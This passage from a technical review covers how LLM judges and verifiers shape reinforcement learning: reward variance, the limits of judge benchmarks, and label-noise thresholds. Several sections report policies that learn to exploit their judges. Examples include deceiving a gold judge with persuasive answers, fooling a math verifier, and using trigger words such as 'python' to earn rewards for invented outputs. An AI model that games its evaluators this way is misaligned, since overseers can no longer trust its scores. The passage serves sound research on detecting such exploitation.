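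Rankings of judges are especially vulnerable to weaknesses shared with the gold judge. If two judges are equally easy to exploit but only one shares the gold judge's weaknesses, the policy trained against that one will get the higher gold score. Most of these studies build their judges from the gold judge's labels or reasoning, which makes shared weaknesses more likely. This may partly explain the benefits of larger judges, since a larger model can imitate the gold judge more closely. Wang's results also favour larger judges within each family, and they avoid this problem because persuasive wording can't change a score based on an answer key.

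Best-of-n results, such as the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues tested, are less vulnerable to deceptive answers, because best-of-n can select such an answer only if the original policy already generates it.

A second gold judge helps if its weaknesses differ from the first one's. GPT-4.1 was a weak check on gpt-oss-120b in this respect, since OpenAI developed both. Wang tested whether judges share weaknesses by showing a Llama judge wrong answers that Qwen judges had accepted. Answers accepted by the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's error rate, while those accepted by the 3- and 7-billion-parameter ones raised it somewhat. If this holds more widely, the wrong answers that a strong judge accepts are also the ones that the judge checking it is most likely to accept.

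A gold judge that is reliable in one experiment may also be unreliable in another. Liu and colleagues' policies deceived gpt-oss-120b, but when the same model was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, its scores stayed close to the panel's throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues had it check answers against specific criteria, which may leave less room for persuasion than a single overall score.

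Reading the answers can reveal problems that scores don't show. In one of the creative-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the version with the highest gold rating began with the same line. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by inspecting about a hundred answers by hand. The gold judge had already scored a thousand answers at each checkpoint, and those scores had not revealed it.

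## Why the most accurate judge may not be the best teacher

Developers usually compare judges by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons. Accuracy matters in training. In Wang's experiments, judges with a higher AUC, a related measure, tended to be exploited less deeply. But accuracy depends only on which answer the judge scores higher, not by how much, and it is measured on test answers that may differ from those the policy writes.

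### How far apart the scores are

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a judge used for reinforcement learning must also give clearly different scores to the answers its policy is likely to write. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

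Here $\bar r$ is the average score. The second form is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers from the policy, so an answer that the policy almost never writes contributes almost nothing.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and two judges score them.

| Answer | Probability | True value | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
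| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Judge C ranks the answers perfectly, but its reward variance is only about 0.00004. Judge D puts answers 2 and 3 in the wrong order and has a variance of about 0.24.

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average reward $\bar r$. If the policy has one adjustable weight per answer, the weight of answer $y$ changes at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$. Judge C's average score is 0.506, and even the best answer scores only 0.014 higher, so the weights change very slowly. If training follows the exact gradient, the average true value rises from 0.3 to 0.45 in about 4 units of training time with Judge D and about 260 with Judge C.

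Judge D's ranking error matters later in training. D scores answer 2 highest, so the policy converges on that answer, which has a true value of 0.5. Judge C would eventually lead the policy to answer 3, which has a true value of 1. Which judge is the better teacher therefore depends on how long training lasts.

With a KL penalty, a policy trained with Judge C may never catch up with one trained with Judge D. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution of the regularised objective has a true value of 0.32 with Judge C and 0.54 with Judge D. Judge C's scores are so close together that the penalty keeps the policy near where it started. A smaller $\beta$ would fix this, but a developer would have to know to use one with Judge C.

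Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the slowdown. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

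For policies with a separate weight for every answer, training with a judge that ranks answers perfectly can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate judge scores one good answer far above the rest. Since the variance of a judge's scores depends on the policy's answers, the best judge for one policy may be a poor one for another. Best-of-n ignores the gaps between scores, so a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for it.

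### Normalisation and labels that record only order

GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel the effect. In the example, it gives the three answers advantages of about −0.9, 0.6 and 2.1 with Judge C, and −1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 with Judge D. The true value now rises about equally fast at first with either judge, but only Judge C leads to the best answer. If scores were exact, normalisation would make the judge with the perfect ranking the better teacher.

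Real scores contain noise, and the division amplifies it. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Only about 30% of the variance in Judge C's scores would then reflect real differences between answers, compared with more than 99.9% for Judge D. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, derives a lower limit on the resulting error in GRPO's gradient for one prompt. Other things being equal, the limit is proportional to $1/(KV)$, where $K$ is the number of sampled answers and $V$ is the variance of their scores. If the variance fell a hundredfold, keeping the limit constant would take a hundred times as many answers.

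GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can ruin a training run. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), the rewards had a normally negligible random variance of about 0.00001. But when every answer in a group deserved the same reward, GRPO scaled this noise up to a variance of 1, and training failed. Normalising over the whole batch instead solved the problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but little difference when they were sparse and exact.

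GRPO's division by the standard deviation of scores may still be worth keeping. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits it with making training more stable, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as a way to adapt the size of each update to the prompt. Neither benefit helps much if the differences between a judge's scores are mostly noise.

With DPO, the size of the gap has no direct effect, so narrow gaps don't slow learning, but they can lead to wrong labels when the judge's scores contain random error. If we draw pairs from the example policy and discard those with two identical answers, Judge C labels every pair correctly without random error, and Judge D mislabels about 14%. With the same random error as before, Judge C mislabels about 21%, because its scores for neighbouring answers are only 0.01 apart, while Judge D still mislabels about 14%.

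### Experiments with less accurate judges

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six judges, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the gold judge. Five were reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth was the gold judge with its scores for half the prompts divided by a thousand, which left its ranking perfect but lowered its variance to 0.11.

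The experiments used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt without dividing by their standard deviation. Gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate judge than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxy judges produced a higher gold reward than training on the gold judge's own scores, which had a variance of only 0.26. This advantage was temporary, since with longer training the gold reward from proxy judges levelled off sooner and could fall.

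After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, though accuracy in that average also covered answers from the public dataset. The correlation with variance alone was much weaker in the repeated experiments: 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 0.39 when the researchers also changed the gold judge, and 0.26 when they first fine-tuned the smaller policy on the judges' training data. Each correlation is based on six judges, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary judges.

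With GRPO, training the policy with that artificial judge would have the same effect as training it with the original gold judge, because the division undoes the shrinking. The paper's GRPO experiments used four public reward models, and the results differed in a way that neither accuracy nor variance explains. Two of the models each ranked 70% of a 1-billion-parameter policy's answer pairs correctly, but training with the one that had lower variance and a slightly lower benchmark score raised gold reward by 0.131, compared with 0.067 for the other.

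Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claim more broadly that moderately accurate judges produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate judges rewarding relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped the judges' training at different points to get accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the policies did best with a judge that was not the most accurate one.

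Chen and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting, but differences in reward variance could explain part of it. The judge that worked best for training the smallest policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate judge on relevance and completeness, but less varied rewards on factuality.

The evidence for the paradox is thin. The judges used to evaluate the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best judges used in training, so some of the apparent improvement may be measurement error. When many judges of similar quality are compared, a less accurate one will often appear to be the best teacher by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one judge architecture. Their result is a reason to test several judges in training, but it doesn't establish that a developer should prefer a less accurate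 one.

### What judge benchmarks predict

A reward model's benchmark accuracy only partly predicts how well it works in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different share of its labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the gold judge, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers measured how accurate each proxy was, and how much of the gain from optimising directly against the gold judge they could get by optimising against the proxy instead. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO.

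If a judge's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, accuracy would settle the matter. An accuracy of $a$ would correspond to a reliability of

$$\lambda = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

so a judge that was right on 75% of random pairs would have a reliability of 0.5, and half of any lead in score would be real. Wen and colleagues found that judges of similar accuracy departed from this pattern. With one gold judge, gold reward hardly fell under heavy best-of-n optimisation, and with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

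The kind of comparison in the test also mattered. The tests that best predicted best-of-n results compared middling answers with poor ones, while those that best predicted PPO results compared very good answers with middling ones. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further towards highly ranked answers, where the judge's mistakes matter most. Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The experiment made its judges worse by reversing labels at random, so their errors may be more alike than those of judges with different biases, and accuracy may predict less well in practice.

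Human votes provide a check that doesn't depend on a gold judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine popular reward models to label answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained a copy of the model on each set of labels with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. Of the measures tested, the reward models' accuracy on an earlier set of human preferences best predicted the voting results, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80, which fits the idea that a policy can exploit any area where its judge is weak.

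With nine judges, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures inflates the figure. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the votes. The largest judge, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated model, about level with the untrained model. A 7-billion-parameter judge beat a 20-billion-parameter judge from the same family by 31 points. Because DPO used fixed answers from the original model, these results don't show how well a judge holds up against a policy that keeps changing.

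Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared both uses of a judge in *RewardBench 2*. In most categories of their benchmark, a judge must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 judges, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The researchers then used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy against 17 judges. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

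| Judges | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The judge with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 judges at best-of-16, yet PPO against it left the policy's score at 54.5, almost where it began. PPO against a judge that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result works out at about 0.72 across all 17 runs, but about −0.72 when the three deliberately bad judges are excluded.

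The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible judge for PPO. Among the decent judges in this experiment, results depended on whether the judge came from the same model lineage as the policy and had trained on similar prompts, which the benchmark didn't capture. It is unclear why lineage mattered so much. A shared lineage isn't always necessary, since Razin and colleagues improved Pythia policies with judges built on Llama and Gemma. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own base model on one's own prompts with a high-scoring judge's recipe, instead of downloading that judge.

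*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) also reports that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the quality of optimised policies. It recommends using the degree of over-optimisation to help design benchmarks, but not making it the sole target.

More recently, Lai and colleagues studied judges that reason, comparing their scores on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with the performance of policies trained against them. Accuracy correlated with performance at only 0.37, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.95. The judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. But developers choosing among good judges face the same problem, because those judges also differ little in accuracy.

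### More accurate verifiers that were easier to exploit

In a more direct example, from mathematics, a judge improved on a test but became a worse teacher. Huang and colleagues studied verifiers, judges that check whether a policy's final answer matches a known correct one. When rule-based verifiers accepted an answer from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they also rejected correct answers in unfamiliar formats, as many as 22% of them on the hardest dataset, and this problem grew with more capable models.

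The researchers therefore gave every answer that the rules rejected to a second verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the second verifier to recognise more correct answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet the policy trained with the improved verifier peaked at 55.6, most of the way back down to the result with rules alone. This was the run mentioned earlier, in which the policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned judge. Rewards from the verifier kept rising while GPT-4o, the gold judge, accepted fewer of the answers.

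This did not show up in the test. Going by the published figures, both versions accepted roughly 2% of the incorrect answers that the rules had rejected on the dataset used for training. But those answers came from models that had never been trained against the verifier. Exposure is a better guide to exploitation because it also takes account of what the policy writes.

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with deliberately misleading answers, such as empty symbols and garbled text. These easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning, whether fine-tuned or not. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a policy trained against one of them showed no sign of exploiting it.

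## How many wrong labels synthetic preference data can bear

Every judge mislabels some answers. Policies can learn from data in which a fifth or more of the labels are wrong, yet training against judges with lower error rates has made policies worse. The result depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword or a format.

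The same distinction applies to preference pairs. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the longer answer is better 700 times and the shorter one 300 times. Judge E finds the better answer, then reverses each label with 30% probability. Judge F always picks the longer answer. Both judges are 70% accurate.

Judge E still correctly labels about 210 of the 300 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so most of its labels are right for every kind of pair, and more data averages out its errors. Judge F labels all 300 of those pairs wrongly. Ten times as much data would contain 3,000 wrong labels that all favour length, which would reinforce the error.

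Lambert's rule of thumb is that synthetic labels have low noise and high bias, which suggests that real judges are often more like Judge F. Most of the reassuring results below, however, come from experiments with errors like Judge E's.

### What a noisy pair is worth

Write a label as +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if the second does. If a labeller reverses a clean label $s$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected noisy label is

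$$(1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon(-s) = (1-2\varepsilon)s$$

Now suppose we want to measure a slight preference, such as how much more often polite answers win than lose. Let $m$ be the average clean label for pairs that put the polite answer first. The noisy labels average $(1-2\varepsilon)m$. The sampling error in an average of $N$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ either way, because each label is still +1 or −1. The ratio of signal to sampling error is therefore

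$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,m}{1/\sqrt{N}} = m\sqrt{(1-2\varepsilon)^2 N}$$

This is the ratio that $(1-2\varepsilon)^2N$ clean labels would give, so each noisy pair is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one.

| Label accuracy | Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Value per pair | Clean pairs that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.64 | 6,400 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 3,600 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1,600 |
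| 60% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that clean preferences are split almost evenly. When one kind of answer wins 90% of clean comparisons, clean labels vary little, so flipped labels add proportionally more noise. Then 10,000 pairs at 70% accuracy are worth only about 640 clean ones.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO. They show that the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible by an amount at most proportional to

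$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping this limit constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or about six times as many at a flip rate of 30%. The proof covers policies of a simple mathematical form, and requires the training answers to cover the relevant features well. It also uses a corrected loss:

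$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ is the DPO loss with the label as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)$ is the loss with it reversed. Averaging the numerator over random flips cancels the reversed loss and leaves $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$ times the clean loss, so the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average.

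Ordinary DPO lacks this correction, so random flips also shrink the differences it learns. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. With 30% of labels flipped, the same response is still favoured, but the preference appears to be 66%, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.66. More data would make the estimate of this smaller difference more precise, but wouldn't restore the original one.

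### Preference training with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction on a model trained to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, using an existing sentiment classifier as the gold judge. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average gold reward of 0.88, while DPO with the corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. PPO with a reward model trained on the flipped labels reached 0.78, and correcting the reward model's loss raised this to 0.94. By the discount above, 10,000 pairs at this flip rate are worth no more than 400 clean ones, but the task was easy and the researchers had already removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

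Other experiments also show small losses at moderate flip rates. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with DPO beat PaLM 2-L, a fixed opponent, 83.0% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped. It had won 47.7% before preference training. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often DPO models ranked preference pairs correctly. Their accuracy fell from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40%, not far above chance. With Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, it fell from 66.2% to 58.8%.

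Performance falls faster as the flip rate approaches a half. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Win rates were still above a half at 45% noise but fell below a half at 50%. This is partly because each increase in the flip rate removes a larger share of the remaining information. Raising the rate from zero to 10% leaves 64% of the information, while raising it from 30% to 40% leaves only a quarter of what remained at 30%.

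That study also found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, but this doesn't hold for every kind of error. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with length-based flips that favoured shorter answers. Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when at least 20% of labels were flipped by length, so a method that allows for noise can make results worse when the errors have a pattern.

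### A threshold for reinforcement learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines how unreliable a reward can be before reinforcement learning makes a policy worse. The rewards it analyses come from correctness checks, which mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0), rather than from preferences.

A correct answer earns 1 with a probability equal to the true-positive rate (TPR), so that is also its expected reward. A wrong answer's expected reward is the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference is the Youden index:

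$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[r\mid \text{wrong}] = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR} = J$$

If a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are wrong, the mean reward is $(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR}$. On average, a correct answer scores $pJ$ above this mean and a wrong one scores $(1-p)J$ below it. GRPO divides both differences by a positive standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. Training therefore makes correct answers more likely on average when $J$ is positive and wrong answers more likely when $J$ is negative. When $J$ is zero, training doesn't consistently favour either. The policy learns nothing about correctness from a prompt it always gets wrong, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

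When random flips affect correct and wrong answers equally, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, the factor in the discount. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Their estimate is proportional to $1/J$ instead of $1/J^2$ because it describes the average update and leaves out sampling noise.

To test the threshold, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 Python problems and added random errors to the test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of unseen problems.

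| Youden index | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the check rejects. As predicted, accuracy changed little at an index of zero and collapsed at −0.1. At an index of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. One likely reason is that, with no false positives, the few accepted answers to hard problems are all correct and get large advantages.

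The theory also predicts that any positive index eventually leads to the same accuracy as clean rewards. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs with noisy rewards were still behind when they ended. The prediction doesn't apply with a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower index moves that point closer to the original policy. Random errors can therefore reduce final accuracy as well as slow training.

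### A threshold for filtered data

Developers can also use a judge to filter synthetic data, discarding the examples it rejects and training on the rest. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for this. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated labels are wrong, and the filter keeps a correct example with probability $\varphi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering if

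$$(1-p)\varphi > p\psi, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < \frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\psi}$$

If the filter keeps 80% of correctly labelled examples ($\varphi$ = 0.8) and 20% of wrongly labelled ones ($\psi$ = 0.2), the threshold is 0.8, so most of the labels it keeps are correct even when almost 80% of the original labels are wrong. Of 100,000 examples with 70% wrong labels, the filter keeps 24,000 correct ones and 14,000 wrong ones. If 85% are wrong, it keeps 12,000 correct and 17,000 wrong, so most of the remaining labels mislead the model.

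Feng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the filtered labels becomes perfectly accurate below the threshold and perfectly inaccurate above it. Real datasets are finite, so data just below the threshold may be of little use. In the example with 70% wrong labels, 37% of the 38,000 remaining labels are wrong. Even if those errors are random, the set is worth at most about 2,600 clean examples after the discount.

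The threshold depends only on the ratio of $\varphi$ to $\psi$. A filter that keeps 8% of correct examples and 2% of wrong ones has the same threshold as the one above, but leaves a tenth as much data.

This threshold, unlike Rad's, depends on how often the generator is wrong. A judge with the same acceptance rates has a Youden index of 0.6, so Rad's analysis predicts that reinforcement learning will improve even a policy that is wrong 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning also makes low-scoring answers less likely, whereas training on filtered data teaches the model to imitate every example that remains, so wrong examples can outweigh correct ones if there are enough of them.

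The theorem is about correctness and assumes only two possible labels, so all the wrong labels for a question agree with each other. A preference label also has two possible values, so the result is a reasonable analogy for filtering preference pairs, though Feng and colleagues didn't test that. The threshold is too pessimistic for longer answers that can be wrong in many ways. If a policy is right 15% of the time, imitating filtered answers that are right 41% of the time could still improve it.

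In one experiment, a model learned to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its preferred answer was correct to within 1% for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was this accurate for 60% of matrices, but choosing the candidate it considered most probable still gave only 19%. The data contained better answers that the model couldn't identify by itself. In another experiment, on news summaries written by Llama 2, filtering with the newer Llama 3 gave worse results than filtering with Llama 2 itself, so a stronger model isn't always a better filter. (Repeated rounds of filtering come up later, with models that judge their own answers.)

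### A grid of error rates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They randomly changed some of the test results during training, then measured the trained models on 90 other problems with the correct test results.

In their main experiment, they reversed the results for all 16 answers to a problem at once, with probability $\varepsilon$. With clean rewards, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.890 late in training. Its average stayed within one percentage point of this at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could exceed one point. At 40%, the peak score was about 8 points lower than with clean rewards.

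The researchers also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. The table shows the highest score in each run. For comparison, the score was 0.900 with clean rewards and 0.487 before training.

| False-negative rate | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
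| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. For each group of answers, one random draw determined whether every pass became a failure, and another determined whether every failure became a pass. If only one of these happened, all the answers got the same reward and the policy learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged, so differences between swapped cells are due to chance, and almost every cell is a single run.

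In the bottom-right cell, both rates are 50%, so reversed groups are as common as unaffected ones and the test results carry no useful signal on average. The score still rose from 0.487 to 0.781. The researchers had left the reward's penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code unchanged, and the model could improve by learning to avoid it. Some of the gain in the other cells may have the same source.

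Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise. If all 16 answers are correct, a reversal gives them all zero, which has no effect in GRPO. An error in just one makes a correct answer look like the only failure, nearly four standard deviations below the mean. At a noise rate of 10%, the Qwen3 model's peak score was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed individual answers and 0.854 when they reversed individual tests. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

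Finally, they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each answer would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. This happened even though the smaller judge correctly identified over 90% of true passes. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and the kind of errors they made. Still, the smaller judge lowered the score far more than reversing 30% of groups at random did.

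### Persistent errors that did little harm

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out over training. A weak set of tests, however, accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of these repeated errors in an experiment with a preregistered design and main analysis.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems in 400-step runs. Five runs used the original tests for rewards, about three per problem, and five used a separate collection with about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On unseen problems, however, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the others. The upper 95% confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had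 set beforehand.

Zhang judged that about 48% of this model's 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs contained real mistakes, while many of the others had failed the larger collection because of faults in its tests. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest category, all 55 programs were different. A program that exploits a gap in the tests for one problem usually doesn't work on another, so the policy had no general trick to learn. Two other model families gave similar results, but all the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer-trained ones might learn such a trick.

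Persistent errors can harm training even when the model can't exploit them. Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) re-examined claims that models could learn mathematics from entirely wrong answer keys almost as well as from correct ones, and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Training on answers that really were wrong gave results 8% to 10% worse than training on clean data. When models were trained to translate questions into database queries, real human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the wrong mathematics answers came from the model's own mistakes, which makes them quite different from random flips.

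### Why the thresholds don't prevent exploitation

Egashira and colleagues show how much the pattern of errors matters. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal sums and planted one flaw in the correctness check in each run. Moderate random errors and rejecting correct answers in a common format both slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

A check that rejected every answer in English still didn't prevent learning. At first it rejected almost all correct answers, so its Youden index was barely above zero. The smaller model then switched to Chinese and kept improving.

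False positives had more varied effects. In *Checking the Checkers*, when the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below its normal peak and finished at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. With clean rewards, it finished at 85.6%.

The model had learned to associate each word with a way of answering. "Certainly" came before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", the model wrote something like a program and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger was most harmful when it appeared mainly in wrong answers and was common before training, while rare triggers of this kind tended to die out.

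A lower error rate can still lead to worse results. One version of the check accepted answers close to the correct number on either side. Accepting them on only one side reduced the initial false-positive rate but made the results worse, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

These results are compatible with the thresholds, which assume that error rates stay fixed. The Youden index averages over all the wrong answers that the policy currently writes, and training can change that mix. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong answers, but 95% of wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, the false-positive rate is 5.9% and the index is 0.84, which looks excellent. But a wrong answer with the phrase already has a better chance of reward than a correct answer. If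 training continues until 95% of wrong answers contain it, the false-positive rate is 90.5% and the index is just below zero. The judge hasn't changed at all. (The earlier comparison of larger judges described such rises in trained policies.)

Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training but keep them fixed in their experiments. Their main analysis also gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance, so it can't represent a policy that moves from mistakes the judge catches to mistakes it misses. Feng's threshold has a similar limitation, because a filter's acceptance rates on one generator's data may not hold for the next generator.

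DPO on stored pairs satisfies the assumption of a fixed error rate, but the policy can still learn a systematic labelling error as if it were a real preference. If developers collect new pairs from the trained policy, the judge's error rate on those pairs may differ.

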